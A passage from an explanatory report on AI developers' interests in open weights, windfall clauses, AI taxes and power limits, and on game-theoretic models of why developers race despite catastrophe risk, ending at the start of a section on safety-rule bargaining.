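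The two sides are closest on distillation. The letter's signatories defend it as a normal technique and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against abuse, and Amodei agreed with that part. Zuckerberg goes further and wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to Chan (2026) in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*.

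Zuckerberg has also asked for fewer restrictions on training data, so his position is consistent. OpenAI and Google want to train freely on other people's copyrighted work, but they object when other companies train on their models' output. The two cases differ, since companies that distill models often break the terms under which they got access. Even so, each company's view of what developers may train on depends a lot on whether it owns the material.

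### Does safety require fewer hands or more?

One safety argument for limits is that nobody can recall published weights. Amodei also worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. If attackers can move that much faster, giving both sides the same model helps the attackers.

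Seger and colleagues similarly argue that only a small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit greatly from having an AI tool for discovering drugs, since the public can get the medicines without it. But other people could easily use the tool to find new toxins.

Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model only if they can examine it. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came from a closed model, gave them a good example. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, after another closed model proved unhelpful in the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. GLM 5.2 worked, but a ban on Chinese models would have made it unavailable.

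Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the more general argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026). He writes that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He wants a research commons where scientists from many institutions can work on frontier models. The comparison with aviation is imperfect, because airlines can ground an aircraft with a dangerous flaw until the maker fixes it, but no one can withdraw every copy of an open model.

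Each side's best example comes from a different kind of danger. Defenders can often repair a software flaw in days, so in cybersecurity wide access may well help them more than it helps attackers. Vaccines take much longer to develop, so Amodei's argument is stronger in biology. The two sides could agree on this and still disagree about wide access to a model that is good at both cybersecurity and biology.

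Keeping a model closed also helps only while nobody else publishes a similar one. Google researchers once withheld the code for an image-generation technique because they feared misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced the technique within 11 days and then published it. A frontier model is far more expensive to reproduce, but Chinese developers have come close.

Zuckerberg finds it "inherently problematic" to claim that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power. The letter's signatories add that if everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure or break-in could affect them all. According to the post in The Code, however, AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly the advantages of scale, and open weights only shift some of that power elsewhere.

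Both are partly right. A customer using an open model can keep working if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. But the customer still needs somebody's computers to run the model and still depends on the developer for the next one, which the developer may not publish, as Meta's customers have already seen.

### The windfall clause

Developers have more interests in common when money or power would shift between them and the public. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) say an AI system has *direct alignment* if it does what its operator wants, and *social alignment* if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its operator wants, but also makes politics more polarized, which the operator knows and ignores. Every developer wants direct alignment, because customers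 pay for it. Social alignment may cost a developer money, and the benefits mostly go to others.

The same is true of sharing wealth. If AI replaces a large part of human work, much of workers' income could go to the owners of AI instead. A *windfall clause* is a developer's promise to give away a share of its profits if they ever become extreme. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed it in 2020, and Seger and colleagues summarize how it would work.

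A developer would sign voluntarily, but the promise would then bind it. It would have to pay in any year when its profits exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1 percent. The money would go to an organization called the Distributor, which would look for projects that do the most for human welfare. The Distributor could make grants to charities, build infrastructure itself, or pass money to governments.

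The threshold of 1 percent of world output is very high. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion a year, so a company would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit to reach it. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year, so Nvidia would be far below the threshold even if it had no costs.

The high threshold makes the promise cheap to give today. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 2 percent chance of making $2 trillion in profit in some future year, and promises to share a tenth of that profit. The promise would cost it $200 billion if it won, but the expected cost is 2 percent of that, or $4 billion. Once a developer knows it has won, the same promise costs the full $200 billion. Agreement is therefore much easier to get before anyone knows who will win. Sharing the winnings might also give developers less reason to race.

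The clause has obvious weaknesses. Payments depend on profits, so a developer that spends its income on growth, as Anthropic does by buying computing power, could become extremely powerful without ever owing anything. A company that earned 1 percent of the world's output could afford a long court fight, or could lobby governments to release it from the contract. Whoever controlled the Distributor would also have a great deal of power.

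No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause, though OpenAI once had something similar. When it first took outside investors in 2019, it capped their returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, as it was trying to raise far more money, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. That stake made the nonprofit very wealthy on paper, but the nonprofit lost its claim to everything above the cap, which would have mattered most if profits became extreme.

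### Taxes, funds and smaller promises

Developers have been more willing to propose taxes than to promise their own money. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman suggested that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund that would pay every adult American. Landowners would also pay into the fund. OpenAI revisited the idea of a public wealth fund in a 2026 policy paper.

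In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes starting with programs that slow job losses. These include wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, as well as training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would add long-term support such as a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people assets rather than an income.

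A tax on AI companies would transfer money from developers to the public, but the choice of what to tax would determine which developers pay the most. Developers could therefore all endorse higher taxes in principle and then lobby for different ones. A tax on profits would at first take little from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are losing money, and much more from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. A tax on AI revenue would reverse this, since almost all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue comes from AI. Altman's tax on market value would fall heavily on Nvidia and Google, and now also on Anthropic. A capital gains tax would spread the cost over investors in every industry, including many who own no AI shares.

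These proposals don't commit the companies to anything, because only a government can collect a tax. The companies' own promises are smaller. Anthropic has pledged to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers and to provide substantial funding for its policy framework on job losses. Amodei and his co-founders have also personally pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

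Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for communities affected by its data centers, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. This is about 0.7 percent of the $145 billion that Meta may spend on AI infrastructure this year. Local opposition has become one of the main obstacles to building data centers, so the fund may well save Meta more than it costs.

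Some of the policies that developers support could also send public money to large technology companies. Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to build energy and infrastructure faster. The open letter's signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared data and tools for training models. Much of this would help the public, but if governments pay for more computing, some of the money will go to Nvidia for chips and to Microsoft for cloud services.

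### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Developers who want opposite policies often say they want to *democratise* AI. Seger and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, found that people use the word for four aims. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how the developers earn money.

| What people would share | What this means | Developers it helps | Developers it hurts |
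|---|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Nearly all, since users bring in money | Few, unless the developer has to provide it free |
| Development | More people can build and modify models | Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Nvidia and Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Profits | More people get a share of the money | None directly | Those with the most of whatever the government taxes |
| Governance | More people decide how companies build, use and share AI | None directly, though it may restrain a rival | Any developer that would rather decide for itself |

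Developers agree most easily on widening the use of AI. In 2016, Microsoft said it would democratise AI by putting it into every application that people use, which would also help the company sell software. Wider use can also protect people with little money. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse action by the government, such as a lawsuit, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, though somebody would still have to pay the developer.

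Seger and colleagues quote Altman as writing that OpenAI wants the "benefits of, access to, and governance of" advanced AI to be widely shared. That covers profits, use and governance but not development, and sharing development would create more competitors for OpenAI. Zuckerberg's essay emphasizes sharing use and development, which suits Meta.

The aims can also conflict. Democratic governance could lead to less democratic development, because the public might choose to keep some models closed. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should come first, because access to AI isn't good in itself and the people it affects should decide how much of it they want. One method is to choose a representative sample of citizens by lot, let them question experts, and ask them to decide. Meta has run such assemblies on difficult policy questions, including one that was almost worldwide. It matters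 whether the company has to obey the result, because a company can learn a lot from an assembly without being bound by it.

### Limits on other companies' power

Almost every developer says that no one company should have too much power over AI. According to Asianet Newsable, in September Altman described a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one company, person or country become too powerful. Nadella said that a handful of companies should not control the AI ecosystem. Zuckerberg wrote that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so institutions will gain power over individuals if those labs lead.

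Nadella, Zuckerberg and Altman are each talking about other companies. Nadella was talking about the companies that make the models, and his remedy, wide access to many models, would bring more business to Microsoft's cloud. Zuckerberg's distinction between individuals and institutions separates Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta, which reaches billions of individuals, is also a large institution. Altman's warning would apply to OpenAI if it were far ahead, but for now the warning applies at least as well to Anthropic.

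Amodei is a partial exception. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and warned that they could use their products to brainwash users. In June he compared them with the East India Company, which grew powerful enough to act like a state. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants checks on both.

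Some developers have put checks on themselves. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Amodei writes, though, that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Zuckerberg said that Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

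A shared limit on power would require a way to measure power, and the choice of measure would determine which companies are restrained first. A limit based on model capability would first restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One based on number of users would start with Google and Meta, and one based on chip supply would start with Nvidia. Each company can therefore prefer some limit to none and still hold out for the one that restrains its rivals first.

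## Why do developers that fear the same catastrophe still race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that he would probably support a pause in AI development if he could be sure all his rivals would join. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange because it raises the question of why both companies kept racing when their leaders said they would accept a pause.

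The difficulty of enforcing a pause is enough to explain why developers race, even if they agree about the danger and the terms of a pause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If every company reasons this way, they can all end up taking more risk than any of them wanted.

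### A race between two developers

Suppose two identical developers are trying to build a very powerful AI system, and each can be either careful or fast. The winner gets 100. The loser gets 20, because it still has something to sell in a world with better AI. If there is a disaster, both get 0. The *prize* is what a developer gains by being ahead of its rivals, which here is 100 minus 20, or 80.

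If both developers are careful or both are fast, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 60. If only one is fast, it wins 90 percent of the time, so its expected payoff rises to 92 and its rival's falls to 28. These payoffs assume there is no disaster, but speed raises that risk from 5 percent if both are careful to 20 percent if one is fast and 35 percent if both are.

Each value in the first row of the table is the expected gain multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. For example, if both developers are careful, each can expect 95 percent of 60, or 57. The other two rows change the danger or the prize.

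| Version of the race | Careful, rival careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 73.6 | 22.4 | 39 |
| Greater danger | 57 | 46 | 14 | 18 |
| Smaller prize | 57 | 54.4 | 41.6 | 39 |

In the original version, a developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, the developer gets 73.6 by being fast and 57 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the developer gets 39 by being fast and 22.4 by being careful. So both race and get 39 each, when they could have had 57 each if both had been careful.

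Both developers know that racing raises the risk of disaster from 5 to 35 percent, and neither is reckless. They still race because a developer that speeds up gains 16.6 while its rival loses 34.6, and a selfish developer considers only its own gain.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to be careful is worth little, because each developer would gain by breaking it whatever it expected the other to do. A fine would work if a fast developer expected to pay more than 16.6.

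Now suppose speed is more dangerous, with a disaster risk of 50 percent if one developer is fast and 70 percent if both are. A developer with a careful rival now prefers to be careful too (57 against 46), since speeding up is likely to destroy what it hoped to win. But a developer with a fast rival still prefers to be fast (18 against 14). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

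In this version a promise can help, because each developer wants to keep it as long as the other does. They don't need much confidence in each other. With these numbers, a developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 27 percent likely to be careful.

That takes a lot of danger, though. A developer with a careful rival would have to believe that its own speed pushed the risk above 38 percent. People's estimates of the danger vary enormously, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own. If the risk with two fast developers were 80 percent instead of 70, even a developer with a fast rival would choose to be careful, because racing would leave it with only 12.

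Shrinking the prize for winning can also make developers careful, even if the danger stays the same. If the risks are the original ones but the winner gets 70 and the loser 50, the total is still 120, but the prize falls from 80 to 20. Being careful is then each developer's best choice whatever the other does. Google's stake in Anthropic already shrinks the prize a little for Google, which would own part of the winner if Anthropic won. Anthropic would get no such share if Google won.

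### Five conditions for cooperation

OpenAI's 2019 argument about "shared downside" came from a longer paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI. The paper lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each condition corresponds to a number in the worked example.

| Condition | What it means | In the original race |
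|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer is more confident that the other will be careful | The chance it gives to a careful rival |
| Shared upside | Both expect more from mutual care | 57 |
| Low exposure | A careful developer loses less if its rival is fast | 22.4 |
| Low advantage | A fast developer gains less from a careful rival | 73.6 |
| Shared downside | Both expect less from racing each other | 39 |

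A developer should be careful if care has a higher expected payoff than speed, given how likely its rival is to be careful. In the original race, no amount of trust makes care the better choice, because speed has the higher payoff even against a rival that is certain to be careful. The four payoffs would have to change first. In the more dangerous race, the outcome depends on how much each developer trusts the other to be careful.

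An audit that only shows whether a rival is keeping its promise builds the trust that developers need in the dangerous race, but it is nearly useless in the original one. A fine lowers the 73.6 and can work in both.

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race each other into selling untested medicines because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very expensive for the company that sells it. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

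A legal cap on accident damages would weaken the pressure further. Using a model of companies deciding when to deploy, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) reaches the stronger conclusion that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin. It also calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But a court can't collect anything after a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, so a developer would have to pay for the risk in advance, for example through compulsory insurance.

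Two developers that deal with each other repeatedly are more likely to cooperate than the example suggests. Each can be careful today to build trust, and can threaten to speed up if the other cheats. But Askell and colleagues warn that this may not hold if AI progress becomes very rapid, because the race would then be more like a single decision. A company that expected AI to build much better AI within a year or two would have little time to punish a rival for cheating, or to regain its trust after cheating itself.

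They acknowledge that they simplify. In reality, companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and may not be able to tell whether rivals are keeping their word. They also assume that being first is worth something, but in some industries later entrants do better because they copy what the leader paid to discover.

### Where the race models come from

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by luck and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

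A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and each other team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a measure of how much it minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind at all, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little likelier to win, but also a little likelier to cause a disaster if it does. Each team cuts until the two effects balance, which happens at

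safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

where μ is the highest capability a team can have (and safety can't go above 1). A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If enmity falls to one half, two teams choose complete safety, while five still leave a 60 percent chance of disaster.

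Enmity has the same effect here as the prize does in the example. Sharing the winnings should therefore make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this by adding to the model a windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of its winnings. If the donations go to causes that the losers also value, losing becomes less bad, and each company has less reason to cut safety in order to win.

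Suppose two companies, with μ and enmity both at 1, know each other's capabilities, and the winner must donate half its winnings to causes that both companies value at 80 percent of money they keep. By their formulas, the donation rule lowers the risk of disaster from 67 to about 45 percent. Each company's expected payoff roughly doubles despite the donation, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

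The result depends on how much the companies value the causes. If they don't value them, the clause has no effect on safety in this model, because it shrinks the winner's payoff without making the loser better off. The clause would work best if competitors agreed on the recipients before they knew who would win.

Bova and colleagues also found that companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. The researchers assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This condition protects a signatory from giving money away while its rivals keep theirs, but a single refusal would stop the scheme. The condition also doesn't solve the problem of making an extremely powerful winner pay.

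### More companies, less safety

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Extra teams can make it safer only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows just its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides limited resources, such as computing power and skilled staff, between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

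They also find a critical market size. A company expects to benefit from achieving AGI below that size, but above it the companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

This helps explain why executives spend billions of dollars building a technology that they warn could cause a catastrophe. Their warnings may be sincere. A company that would like to spend more on safety, but can't afford to while its rivals don't, has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone. So a request for common rules doesn't show that a company is altruistic or that it is trying to keep competitors out.

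In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies it can also reduce the risk of disaster, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The leading developers would gain a lot from such a policy, but smaller ones such as Cohere might not survive it.

The argument for fewer companies is also incomplete, because the model covers only speed and safety. A company with few competitors can raise its prices and gather political power. A public project that puts safety first might get some of the benefit without these harms. The model suggests that a cautious public entrant can lead private companies to be more careful.

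### What rivals can see

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, and μ and enmity both set to 1, the risk is 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent when every team knows all of them. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. It can be more careful when it sees a large gap, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk from close races.

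Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion because companies in their model can react to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns about a rival can use the information only to beat it. If companies can watch each other and change their behavior, they can also use information to reward restraint.

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that each develop AI until they choose to stop, after which they can't start again. Developing the technology carries a risk of disaster, which grows or stays the same as the technology advances. A company keeps going as long as another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of losing everything. For example, if a month of progress adds 3 percent to profits and carries a 1 percent risk, the company continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk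 is high enough, each company prefers to stop if its rival also stops.

When each company sees the other's decision immediately, neither ever goes beyond that point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue. If the companies learn of each other's decisions too slowly, this reasoning fails, and in some outcomes neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

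Whether companies stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops racing. With little trust, both race to disaster, and with moderate trust, both stopping immediately and both racing endlessly are stable outcomes. Greater openness can then make things worse before it makes them better, because a company that can quickly find out that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first, and so is the rival.

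*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published in September, presents a later model in which companies can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady rate, slower than a company's top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company stays below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and moving further above the threshold never makes a disaster less likely.

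Suppose the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold, two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both advance at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. If both companies slow down to keep pace with safety, they give up half of that growth, or 5 percentage points a year. They therefore do better by pacing together than by racing together if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. If profits could grow faster, the risk would have to be higher to make pacing worthwhile. This makes pacing harder to justify in AI, where sales are growing steeply.

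Each company must also resist the temptation to pull ahead while the other is pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If the danger is low, the companies race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing from an even start.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The worked example passes through the same stages as its risks rise. In the middle region, the companies could be stuck in a race that both would like to leave, even though their interests don't conflict. A believable joint announcement might be enough to get them out there, but it would do nothing in the low region.

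Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster or developers are more patient. But even if safety advanced almost as fast as a company's top speed, racing would still be stable at some level of danger, so better safety research is not a substitute for agreement.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, companies can see how capable their rivals are. When companies can instead hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Real developers do keep their best models private for a while. Outsiders presumably learned how good Anthropic's unreleased models were at attacking encryption only when Anthropic told them. An embedded evaluator could help rivals learn about new capabilities sooner, but only if they find out what the evaluator sees. If the evaluator reports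 only to the developer, or to the public long afterwards, rivals would remain nearly as suspicious as before.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to give a speed in months, which none of the models above does. It models three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

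When the companies race, each puts half of its computing into capability research, and they finish in 18 months. If a rule set the same research share for all of them, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and writes that they describe a scenario and don't estimate any company's capabilities or the real risk. The large benefit from delay depends on the assumption that each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. If the research didn't reduce the danger, delay could add to the risk, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models.

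Gan separates two reasons companies race. They are competing for the prize, and each company bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates, which he calls the hazard externality. He estimates how much each reason contributes by removing them from the model one at a time.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 percent if the probability at full speed is 25 percent. The order of removal matters a lot, because a company that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to every other reason for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the more dangerous case and 44 percent in the less dangerous one.

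The prize matters a lot in this model partly because of how Gan set it up. He assumed that racing companies put half of their computing into research and found that impatience and the hazard externality could account for only a small part of that speed. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until it accounted for the rest. The contest's share would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes real companies hurry.

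The method stops working when the probability of catastrophe at full speed falls below about 12 percent, which is roughly where impatience and the hazard externality alone can explain how fast the companies go. If the companies all believed the danger was that small, they would race at least this fast even if speed did nothing to help them win. We therefore can't tell from their speed alone whether they are chasing a prize or are not very worried.

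Four other results bear on proposals that developers have made:

- **One company's restraint.** If a single company adopts the slower pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than if the rule bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since their model suggests that a believable commitment to caution leads competitors to slow down and can leave everyone better off. Both expect rivals to respond, and they differ mainly on how much. A delay of six weeks, like Anthropic's, is probably too short to test either prediction.
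- **More safety spending.** Making every company devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, five times the assumed level, lowers the risk from 75 to only about 54 percent, because the companies keep racing. For the same reason, the White House Accord, which audits safety and leaves speed alone, doesn't slow the race in the model.
- **More companies.** Each additional company makes the others willing to accept more danger for the sake of speed. Total risk rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculates, which agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.
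- **Open publication.** If every company published its capability findings at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, because its discoveries would also advance everyone else's models.

The last result requires much more openness than any developer offers, so it supports open weights less than it seems to. Publishing a finished model's weights months after training it, as Meta has done, leaves the developer plenty of time to get ahead. Gan adds that real companies keep some research private and that published findings reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control, so the model doesn't cover the risk that a terrorist uses a published discovery to make a weapon.

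The common rule maximizes the companies' expected gains, so it may not be the best rule for the public. It leaves out both the benefits to customers and the losses that a catastrophe would inflict on everyone else. People who don't own AI shares but could die in a disaster might well want to go even slower.

### People playing the race

A model can show what a calculating company would do, but executives are people, who may race because they enjoy risk or hate to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants race against each other in a game to see what drove their choices.

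In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 and also paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize of 100, or the two players split it if tied. But the winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk grew with the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

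The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that a player was more likely to make an unsafe choice if the opponent had just made one. The odds rose by about 84 percent (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), so someone who would otherwise have made an unsafe choice half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time.

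The effect of falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, a larger lead if anything made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

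The rules of the game may partly explain why players took risks even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent. A single unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who is always safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that choice would carry only a 10 percent risk of a setback and would be worth about 99, compared with 59 for each player if both were always safe and tied. The size of the prize, more than human nature, made a single unsafe choice a very good bet.

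The experiment also has no shared hazard, because a setback hurts only the winner who took the risks. A real catastrophe would hurt the careful company too. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people hold back when their own speed endangers everyone, which is the question that matters most for AI. It does tentatively support the idea that people take more risks when others do, so it might help if one company visibly held back early on.

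Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in races of two to five players. Unsafe play did not steadily increase with the number of players. This result is only weak evidence against the models of competition, because the language models' play is poor evidence about what companies would do. The language models often lost track of the state of the race even when they recalled the rules correctly, and describing the same game differently could change their choices.

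### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the developers agree about the danger. If they disagree, one sceptic can start a race that the other developer would have preferred to avoid. In the more dangerous version of the worked example, if one developer knows the true risks but its rival thinks that speed adds no danger, the rival will be fast whatever the other does. The worried developer knows this and does better by racing too, because it gets 18 by racing and only 14 by being careful.

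The models also understate the cost of pausing. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a company that pauses still earns money from the technology it already has. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed such large contracts for computing that a long pause would hurt them financially even if every rival paused on the same day. Perhaps they could renegotiate some of these contracts, but their suppliers, which include Google and Microsoft, would then bear part of the cost.

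Other omissions make the race look worse than it is. The models mostly treat disaster as all or nothing, and they usually assume it hurts everyone equally. In many industries, smaller accidents come first and mainly hurt the company responsible, as OpenAI found when California sued it. Customers also avoid products that misbehave, so some safety work helps a company win. These pressures encourage companies to be careful even without an agreement, though they are weakest for dangers that cause no early accidents.

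The largest omission may be the differences between companies, which are alike in most of these models. If two identical companies agree to slow down, they would naturally slow by the same amount, and neither would have much reason to object. Real developers differ in rank, income and computing power, so Meta and Anthropic could both prefer some common pace to an open race but disagree about what it should be.

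## Why do developers that want safety rules fight over their terms?

Two developers can both want a safety standard but prefer different ones. Suppose standard A matches how developer 1 already tests its models, and standard B matches developer 2's methods. The table shows each developer's gain per year.

| Outcome | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A | 10 | 6 |
| Standard B | 6 | 10 |
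| No agreement | 3 | 3 |

Both developers do better with either standard than with none, but each wants the other to give way. While they argue, each gets 3 a year instead of at least 6. Fines and inspections wouldn't settle the argument, because neither developer wants to cheat.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that governments mostly disagreed about which of several mutually beneficial arrangements to choose, and that power usually decided the outcome. No country could divide up radio frequencies alone, so governments made common rules, which changed as power shifted between them. In broadcasting and satellite observation, power was unevenly distributed and governments didn't share basic principles, so they made no common rules.

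Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that most agreements require governments to choose a deal and then stop each other from breaking it. In his model, two governments each hold out for the deal they prefer until one gives way. A deal that will matter for a long time is easier to enforce, because a government that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But good terms are also worth more in a long-lasting deal, so both sides hold out longer.

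Suppose new technology will make the standard in the table obsolete on a fixed date. Getting its own standard is worth an extra 4 a year to a developer, or 8 with two years left and 40 with ten. A developer loses 3 a year by holding out, the difference between 6 and 3, however long is left. With two years left, it should keep arguing only if it thinks the other will give way at a rate of at least about 38 percent a year. With ten years left, 7.5 percent is enough. If neither gives way at the start, Fearon's reasoning implies an average delay of about ten months for the two-year standard and four years for the ten-year one.

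A rule that expires or comes up for regular review should therefore be easier to agree on, though companies may be more tempted to cheat as a rule's expiry date approaches.

Fearon also found that nobody has a reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect anyone to enforce, so hard bargaining over a law is a sign that companies expect it to matter. The same finding may explain why the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all sign a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, while companies fight for months over a clause about audits.

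A company that loses little without an agreement on safety rules can hold out for better terms. Companies also don't know each other's limits, so each has a reason to exaggerate how much a proposal would hurt it.

### Where the money is in a safety rule

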